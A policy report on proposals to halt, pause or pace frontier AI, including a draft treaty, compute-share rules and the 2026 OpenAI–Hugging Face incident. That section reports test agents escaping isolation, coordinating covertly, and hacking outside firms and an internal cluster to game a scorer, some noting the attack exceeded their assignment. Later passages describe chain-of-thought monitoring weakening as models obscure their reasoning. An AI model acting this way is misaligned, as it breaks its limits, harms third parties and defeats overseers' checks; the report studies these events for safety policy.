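# Slowing frontier AI development: designs for a pause or pacing mechanism, and the link between safety incidents and regulation

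## What pausing and pacing AI mean, and why they became a serious proposal in 2026

Proposals to slow AI development focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. The term includes models that a developer uses internally and has not released. Governments or companies could ban development past some level, stop it for a while, ration the computing power it uses, cap how much models may improve in a given period, or require evidence of safety before each step. For years, most supporters of such measures were academics, AI sceptics and campaigners outside the industry. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that founders and chief scientists of the leading companies began to join them in the summer of 2026.

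### Training, inference and compute

A developer first trains a model and then runs it. In training, the developer puts huge amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal parameters to improve the results. Running a trained model is called inference. Inference for customers is external inference, but a company can also run its models for its own staff, including those who build the next model.

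Both activities use compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. This total measures the computation used to train a model, but a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

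Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, for example by writing code and running experiments. It is already well under way. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Automated research also blurs the line between training and inference, because a company that runs thousands of copies of a model to do research is using inference compute for development.

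Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a cycle in which each generation of AI speeds up the building of the next. People disagree about how far it could go. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), an essay on how a slowdown might work, the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes a strong version, in which progress accelerates into something like an intelligence explosion, from a weak one, in which AI-assisted research merely moves faster than institutions can respond. He considers the strong version unproven but thinks the weak one could be reason enough to slow down.

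### Halt, pause and pacing

A halt is a ban on developing AI beyond a set level, with no fixed date for resuming. For example, the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Those conditions might take years to meet, or might never be met. The statement has about 134,000 signers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence.

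A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier models. The best-known request for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and inclusive of every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

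Pacing means controlling how fast frontier AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Leicht rejects a pause because he thinks it would probably be a mistake, with development later resuming from a worse position. He compares pacing to flattening a curve, with development moving faster when security and public institutions are coping and slower when they are not. He distinguishes three ways to pace development.

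- Input limits reduce the resources, chiefly compute, that developers spend on making models better. A company under such a limit could still use its remaining chips to serve customers or to study safety.
- Safety gates make further development wait until a developer has met a set standard. The length of the delay then depends on how hard the standard is to meet.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period, whatever resources a company has and however safe its models appear.

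Leicht argues that a slowdown would last only if governments combined all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation. A person can want strict safety standards and have no view on speed, or oppose most safety rules and still want slower progress so that society has time to react. He worries that a freely downloadable model may appear while defenders are still repairing the flaws exposed by an earlier model of the same strength, and that a legislature may need longer to pass a bill than a company needs to produce a new generation of models.

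In practice, these categories overlap. A safety gate halts development if no developer knows how to pass it, and a speed limit set to zero for six months is a pause. Much therefore depends on who sets the thresholds and limits and who can change them.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The benchmark, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find the upper limit of their ability. Each agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) ran in an isolated environment without internet access.

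The agents exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

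The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and an investigator from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used an improvised message board to post more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

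In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as fixed on obtaining the test's solutions. METR instead interprets the attack on Hugging Face as mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found ways to produce passing answers without solving their tasks, but in their recorded reasoning they expected the scorer to reject those answers. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing. Many of the agents were working on tasks that were impossible as set. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond their assignment,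 but continued anyway.

The direct harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer material the agents reached there was benchmark solutions in five datasets. The agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left exposed, and entered four accounts on four other services. Modal says its own platform stayed secure. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs, while Hugging Face had to rebuild machines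 and replace credentials.

Nearly everything known about the harm comes from the companies involved, although OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike help check its findings. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says the agreed scope excluded questions including the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's text, though METR states that, except where marked, no redaction affected anything important to its conclusions. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that there was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the hack. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore good estimates, and the account of motives is an interpretation of the record.

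People drew different lessons from the episode. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognize the significance of this. Better monitoring and internal communication might therefore have prevented the attack without slowing development. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, doubts that such fixes can last. She told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months, and she called for rules that bind every developer. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolation, monitoring and alignment work (trying to make a model's aims match what its developers intend). It also said it would pace capabilities when its safeguards could not otherwise keep up.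 Sam Altman, its chief executive, had by then talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They do not mention the incident. They say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may then need the option to slow development, but competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from doing so alone.

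The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. The statement had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The statement's own page then showed 1,171 names. The count reached 1,273 by 30 July (Le360, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*) and later passed 1,300, with signers from nearly a dozen companies (SmarterX, *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*).

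The request is narrow and commits no company to slowing down, then or later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause. Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race towards it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. People with such different hopes could sign the same sentence because it did not specify a mechanism. Leicht complains of the same problem in the wider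 debate, where it is easy to favour pacing frontier development but much harder to defend any particular way of doing it.

Over three years, the idea moved from an outside campaign to the companies' own plans. The 2023 letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the six-month pause it called for did not happen. The letter quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, which is effectively an input limit. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The Hugging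 Face incident and the employees' statement followed in July, and in August OpenAI promised to pace capabilities when needed. Between September and December, Amodei argued for pacing in a series of essays, and Mark Zuckerberg, by Leicht's account, suggested that Meta might move some of its compute from research to inference.

By the end of 2026 the debate had settled around three broad positions. Supporters of a halt want nobody to build systems beyond a certain level until there is strong evidence that they can be controlled. Supporters of pacing want development to continue at a deliberately chosen speed. Others would not limit the speed and would rely on safety work, meaning alignment research, monitoring and security that improve as the models do. The three groups disagree largely about whether safety work can keep up at the present speed, and whether any limit would last once a rival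 had reason to break it.

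## The case for an international halt or long delay

The main aim of a halt is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. It contains the text of a treaty and the reasons for each article.

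### Why stop before the danger is clear

Scher and colleagues start from the claim that alignment is not on track. Training produces a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the model has or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues say developers have not solved even much easier problems. Users can still word requests so that models give answers their developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. They expect harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. The Hugging Face attack, eight months after their paper, fits the claim that the easier problems remain unsolved, since the agents were looking for a way around a scorer. It is not evidence for or against the claim that alignment gets harder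 as models become more capable.

Supporters also argue that nobody knows which training run will produce a dangerous model. A developer can estimate in advance how much compute a run will use, but not what the model will be able to do. Waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting too long, because it is much easier to control a model's training than its use. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The parameters of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, so anyone who has them can easily copy them, and a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

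The case for a halt or long delay also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that governments impose strict precautions on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. The survey figures are opinions rather than measurements, but the argument depends only on the risk being more than tiny and a delay reducing it, not on a precise number.

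On this view, a halt by one country would not achieve much. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### The draft agreement

The treaty's central rule sorts training runs by size.

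- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, anyone may train a model without permission. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that serve as the treaty's unit of computing capacity, would take about a week to perform this many operations.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP**, a developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
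- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, the treaty bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would limit the training of new models to 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what near-frontier models used in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at full speed would reach the limit in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they chose compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts. They call their thresholds best guesses. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download.

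The treaty would work only if governments knew where the chips were. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were training a banned model, the owner would have to switch them off.

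The treaty would also restrict research, which the authors admit is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would cover work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide what to prohibit and what to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Each government would penalise violations at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

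The United States and China would initially be the only members of an executive council, which would act by consensus. Each member could veto decisions of the technical body. Other countries would join the treaty and might later gain a council seat. If a country continued development anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI projects. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and a single development project under international monitoring. The authors think this could take decades.

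They focused on training because in August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence through their use alone. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, governments would have to police inference too, using more invasive means. The 2025 judgement is now much harder to defend, because Claude was writing most of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. A treaty signed today would probably need rules on how companies use the models they already have.

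### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

A fixed cap on training FLOP becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If researchers make training k times as efficient each year, a run of C FLOP after t years matches what a run of C × k^t FLOP achieved at the start. Scher and colleagues use k = 3. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves after one year what 3 × 10^24 FLOP (the size of the DeepSeek-V3 run) achieved at the start, and after two years what 9 × 10^24 FLOP did.

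The true rate is uncertain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the treaty's assumption. But Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, reported in 2026 that estimates now run from 3 to 60 times a year. Here is the same calculation for 3, 10 and 60 times a year, with 10 included as an illustration.

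| Efficiency gain per year | What 10^24 FLOP matches after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold capability steady | Time until 10^22 FLOP matches 10^24 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10^26 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 2 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most for the treaty, because nobody inspects runs below 10^22 FLOP. At the fastest rate, an unmonitored run could match a currently banned one in little more than a year. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

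These rates come from years when companies could hire freely and run as many experiments as they could afford, and a halt would take away much of that freedom. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in a model where spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, but its assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. No one has observed AI research under a binding cap, so choosing between these models is still largely a matter of judgement.

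The treaty tries to deal with the problem through a research ban, meant to slow the improvement in algorithms, and by letting its technical body propose lower thresholds. If delay would be a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days without the council's approval, which either the United States or China can block. This is a weakness in the design because, when the two disagree, the old threshold stays in place and permits more capable models every month as algorithms improve.

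### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a long delay without a full stop. Its year-by-year scenario *AI 2040* (2026), published in July, describes what the group thinks governments should do, a course it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

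Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the steps in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). First the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together by equal amounts. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of copies of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. People and other AIs monitor them, because nobody yet assumes they are trustworthy. The companies build superintelligence only after that work has succeeded.

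The two plans use most of the same mechanisms, but they disagree about whether AI should help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to count on this, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be better researchers but more dangerous to build. Plan A accepts the danger on the grounds that any agreement is unlikely to last for many decades. Alexander notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and a country could be training a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found.

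The project calculates that such a hidden effort would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In a simpler calculation, Carlsmith finds that if compute requirements halve every eight months, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would match a frozen leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Matching a frozen leader is easier than reaching an intelligence explosion, and a secret project would probably progress more slowly than today's companies. Still, Plan A's estimate depends heavily on how far governments can slow algorithmic research as well as track chips.

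### The benefits lost by waiting

Delay has a drawback even if everyone complies. A safe superintelligence might cure diseases and reduce other dangers, and people will die while they wait for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled this trade-off in 2026 from the standpoint of people alive today. According to Carlsmith's summary, Bostrom generally favours a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high, because the choice depends on how fast the risk falls.

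Let p be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if built now, and b the yearly chance of dying from something else. If a safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers p by more than about b × (1 − p). Carlsmith puts b at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If p is 20%, a year's delay would have to lower p by 0.6 percentage points. With Bostrom's figure of 2.5% for b, it would have to lower p by 2 points. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith instead uses the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, which he assumes is 0.1%, and the required reduction is 0.08 points.

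Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily clear these bars for at least a few years, and perhaps for much longer if future generations count. But the same reasoning is awkward for an open-ended halt, because each further year may achieve less once the easier safety work is done. A rule that requires near-certainty could keep development stopped after the delay has become the greater danger. The treaty's defenders can reply that the world would keep some of AI's benefits, since current models would stay in use and research on specific applications would continue. Kokotajlo, who told Semafor "We're not exactly de-growthers," goes further and presents slower development as the way to obtain the benefits.

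### Overhang and a worse restart

An overhang is a stock of unused compute or ideas that builds up during a pause and could cause a jump when it ends. Suppose efficiency still tripled every year during a five-year halt and the world's supply of chips grew fivefold. A company that kept its share of the chip supply would restart with about 1,200 times (3^5 × 5) its earlier effective compute. It could skip several generations of models that safety researchers and the public would otherwise have learned from.

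The draft treaty addresses this objection by restricting research that would improve algorithms and chip designs, and by letting the council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Little overhang would build up if everyone complied, but violations would make the problem worse, because the countries or companies that broke the rules would have most of the new ideas when the halt collapsed. Plan A reduces the overhang for most of its duration by letting capability rise in steps, although its stop in the mid-2030s could create a new one.

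Leicht worries that development would resume from a worse position after a pause, partly because of overhang, but also because governments might have spent their political capital and cautious companies might have lost their lead. Carlsmith shares part of this concern and advises against planning for a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet them. The treaty envisages a monitored development project at the end, but it specifies the ban in far more detail than the process for ending it.

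### Concentration of power

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports preparing to restrain AI, though he worries most that doing so could concentrate power. He thinks this danger is manageable within one country. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration can certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly approve models without controlling them.

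This separation is hard to keep between rival countries. An international body would have to study how a new model works before approving the next step, and the United States would expect any Chinese official on that body to pass the secrets home. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing everything or by merging their efforts into one project, but then a single institution would control the most powerful AI in the world. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Policing algorithms is also dangerous, because research needs no conspicuous building and a government would need frightening surveillance powers to be sure nobody was doing it. Democracies might also give up a lead to authoritarian states.

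Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people could control it. A halt would at least leave time to design institutions first. This is a good reply to the claim that restraint concentrates power more than a race does, but it is weaker against the worry that the concentration would become permanent, since two governments would hold vetoes, perhaps for decades, over a technology that everyone else wants. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

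### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei regards a stop as infeasible and undesirable, although he thinks the danger is substantial and governments are not keeping up. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

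In 2024 Amodei described an alternative, which Carlsmith quotes, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. A halt on equal terms would give up the advantage this strategy relies on. Amodei has since signed the July 2026 statement and argued for pacing, so he now accepts that slowing down may be necessary, but that is still far from supporting a halt lasting decades.

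The treaty proposal counters that a lead is worth little if nobody can control what the leader builds. It concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and it proposes starting with transparency measures that could grow into the full treaty. Carlsmith thinks critics underestimate how quickly political will can change, and notes that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. He guesses that a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that secret work on algorithms might defeat a pause lasting decades. He expects those first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

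## The case for pacing, and limits on the compute used to improve models

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that there was no good way to use a delay in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers can observe the behaviour and try to correct it. Amodei thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have longer to decide what it wants from AI.

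Two developments changed his mind. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do more of the work of building their successors. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, because he thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal judgement, and he assumes that capabilities improve while alignment stays about the same.

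His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals decide. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

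Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate an international deal. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and nobody can reliably estimate how many years it needs.

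### Pachocki's doubts about monitoring

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view to Amodei's. He writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He published the essay on 6 September, the same day OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

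Pachocki worries most about how models generalise. Developers reward good behaviour in the situations they can think of, but more capable models increasingly work in situations unlike those in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face respected one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but they ignored others that OpenAI had taught in different settings. No satisfactory theory predicts which lessons will carry over, so OpenAI has to check. Pachocki thinks this checking may matter even more than the alignment training.

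OpenAI's main check is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, in part because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. He hopes research can fix some of these problems, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

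Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to develop AI quickly. He argues that defenders have a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models, and that they will later need powerful, aligned AI to protect against rogue agents and engineered pathogens. OpenAI is directing its research towards automated AI research because he believes a company that did otherwise would fall behind. He wants to strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI improves, and to coordinate a slowdown when these safeguards cannot keep up. He hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until developers share a set of safety standards.

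Both men want to control the speed of development, and the most popular proposal for doing so is to limit compute. Leicht thinks compute limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, and because even people who dislike regulation can support them. The technology investor David Sacks, a sceptic of recursive self-improvement, has suggested that companies use more of their compute for good products and less for a process they may not be able to control.

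### A pause in which all compute serves customers

The week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) set out four options for the U.S. government. The group wrote them in less than a week and calls them tentative. Two work mainly by limiting compute. The simpler of these is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally.

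To enforce the pause, the government could require companies to use 100% of their compute for external inference, so any chip not serving customers' requests would have to stand idle. AI Futures thinks the government could impose this rule today with almost no preparation, and that the rule should serve as a stopgap until one that allows training is ready. Auditors would not have to judge what a research job was for, because any large research job would break the rule.

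A company could still prepare for the end of the pause. It might generate large amounts of training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep making inference cheaper. A bigger drawback is that the strict version also stops safety experiments, which need chips too. That would waste much of the time Amodei wants to gain, since his case depends on studying current models. AI Futures would like to reserve some compute for safety during a pause, but then auditors would again have to decide which research is safety research.

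Timing also matters. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) describes a "critical window", the range of capability in which preparation does the most good. For alignment, the window may come when models are close to dangerous and capable enough to help with the research. A six-month pause before that point postpones the window without lengthening it, and may even shorten it because of the overhang that builds up in the meantime. This generalizes Amodei's point about 2023. Nobody can be sure when the window has opened, so a government that waits for certainty may miss it.

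In August the AI Futures team disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. Some members thought it was already clearly worthwhile, while others thought it neutral or only slightly good. All of them wanted it from roughly the point they call Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. The U.S. government is further from supporting pacing, at least in public. Two days after Pachocki's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not, Axios reported. Leicht nevertheless expects politicians to turn to a measure this blunt if events frighten them before anyone has prepared a better mechanism.

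### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

The AI Futures Project's second option lets training resume on a much smaller scale. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research, or donate the safety portion to outside nonprofits. It could use the remaining 5% to make its models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the split.

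This would be a big change for most developers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a later proposal from the same group, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean use an invented company to illustrate the starting point. It puts about two-thirds of its compute into capabilities research and about a fifth into serving customers. To reach 70%, it would have to sell more than three times as much inference. It would keep earning revenue, but it might have to cut its prices to find enough demand. A laboratory with no product would be much worse off.

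The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute limits individual training runs, while this rule also covers the experiments that lead up to them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development compute. Most of the rest is used to try out ideas. If a rule delays only the final run, the company will have better methods by the time the run starts. Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) while research continued, and found that it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland suspects the true delay would be slightly longer.

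A regulator would find it very hard to decide what counts as safety research for the safety share of compute, because the company knows far more about the work and most projects improve both safety and capability. AI Futures proposes avoiding this decision by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on that share. An auditor would then mostly need to check that companies had published the work.

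Publication gives companies less reason to spend their safety share of compute on improving their own models. If a company used that share to find a cheaper way to train models, it would pay for every experiment, and its competitors could read the result and use it for free. The company would have done better to spend the compute on something that helped it alone, or on the safety research it was supposed to do. Publication would also let outsiders spot an egregious violation.

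But complete openness would make the research worse. Companies would not want to test safety methods on their real production code if they then had to publish it, so they might experiment on unrealistic substitutes. AI Futures therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Results and code would be public by default, except for types of code exempted in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full record and make sure that any gain in capability was published. The share would rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research and little else.

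### Why a fixed share stops working

Suppose a company spends 50% of its compute on improving models, and a new rule caps this share at 5%. Its research compute immediately falls tenfold. But the company keeps buying chips, and if the cap stays at 5%, its research compute doubles whenever its total compute does. After about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), its research compute is back at its original level.

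This table shows the result for three shares. The doubling times are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Share left for capabilities research | Reduction from 50% | Doublings needed to undo it | Time if compute doubles yearly | Time if compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 times | 3.3 | 40 months | 20 months |
| 10% | 5 times | 2.3 | 28 months | 14 months |
| 15% | 3.3 times | 1.7 | 21 months | 10 months |

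The 10% row is probably the fairest guide to the AI Futures proposal. In its own modelling, the group assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective reduction is from 50% to 10%, or fivefold.

After 3.3 doublings, the company in the first example would still have only a tenth of the research compute it would have had without the rule. But it would be using as much compute for research as it did before the rule, and with better algorithms. To keep research compute constant, a regulator would have to halve the permitted share at every doubling, taking it from 5% to about 0.5% after 3.3 doublings. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this problem, although a regulator would still have to lower it as algorithms improved. An absolute limit would also remove the advantage that a percentage gives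 to the company with the most chips.

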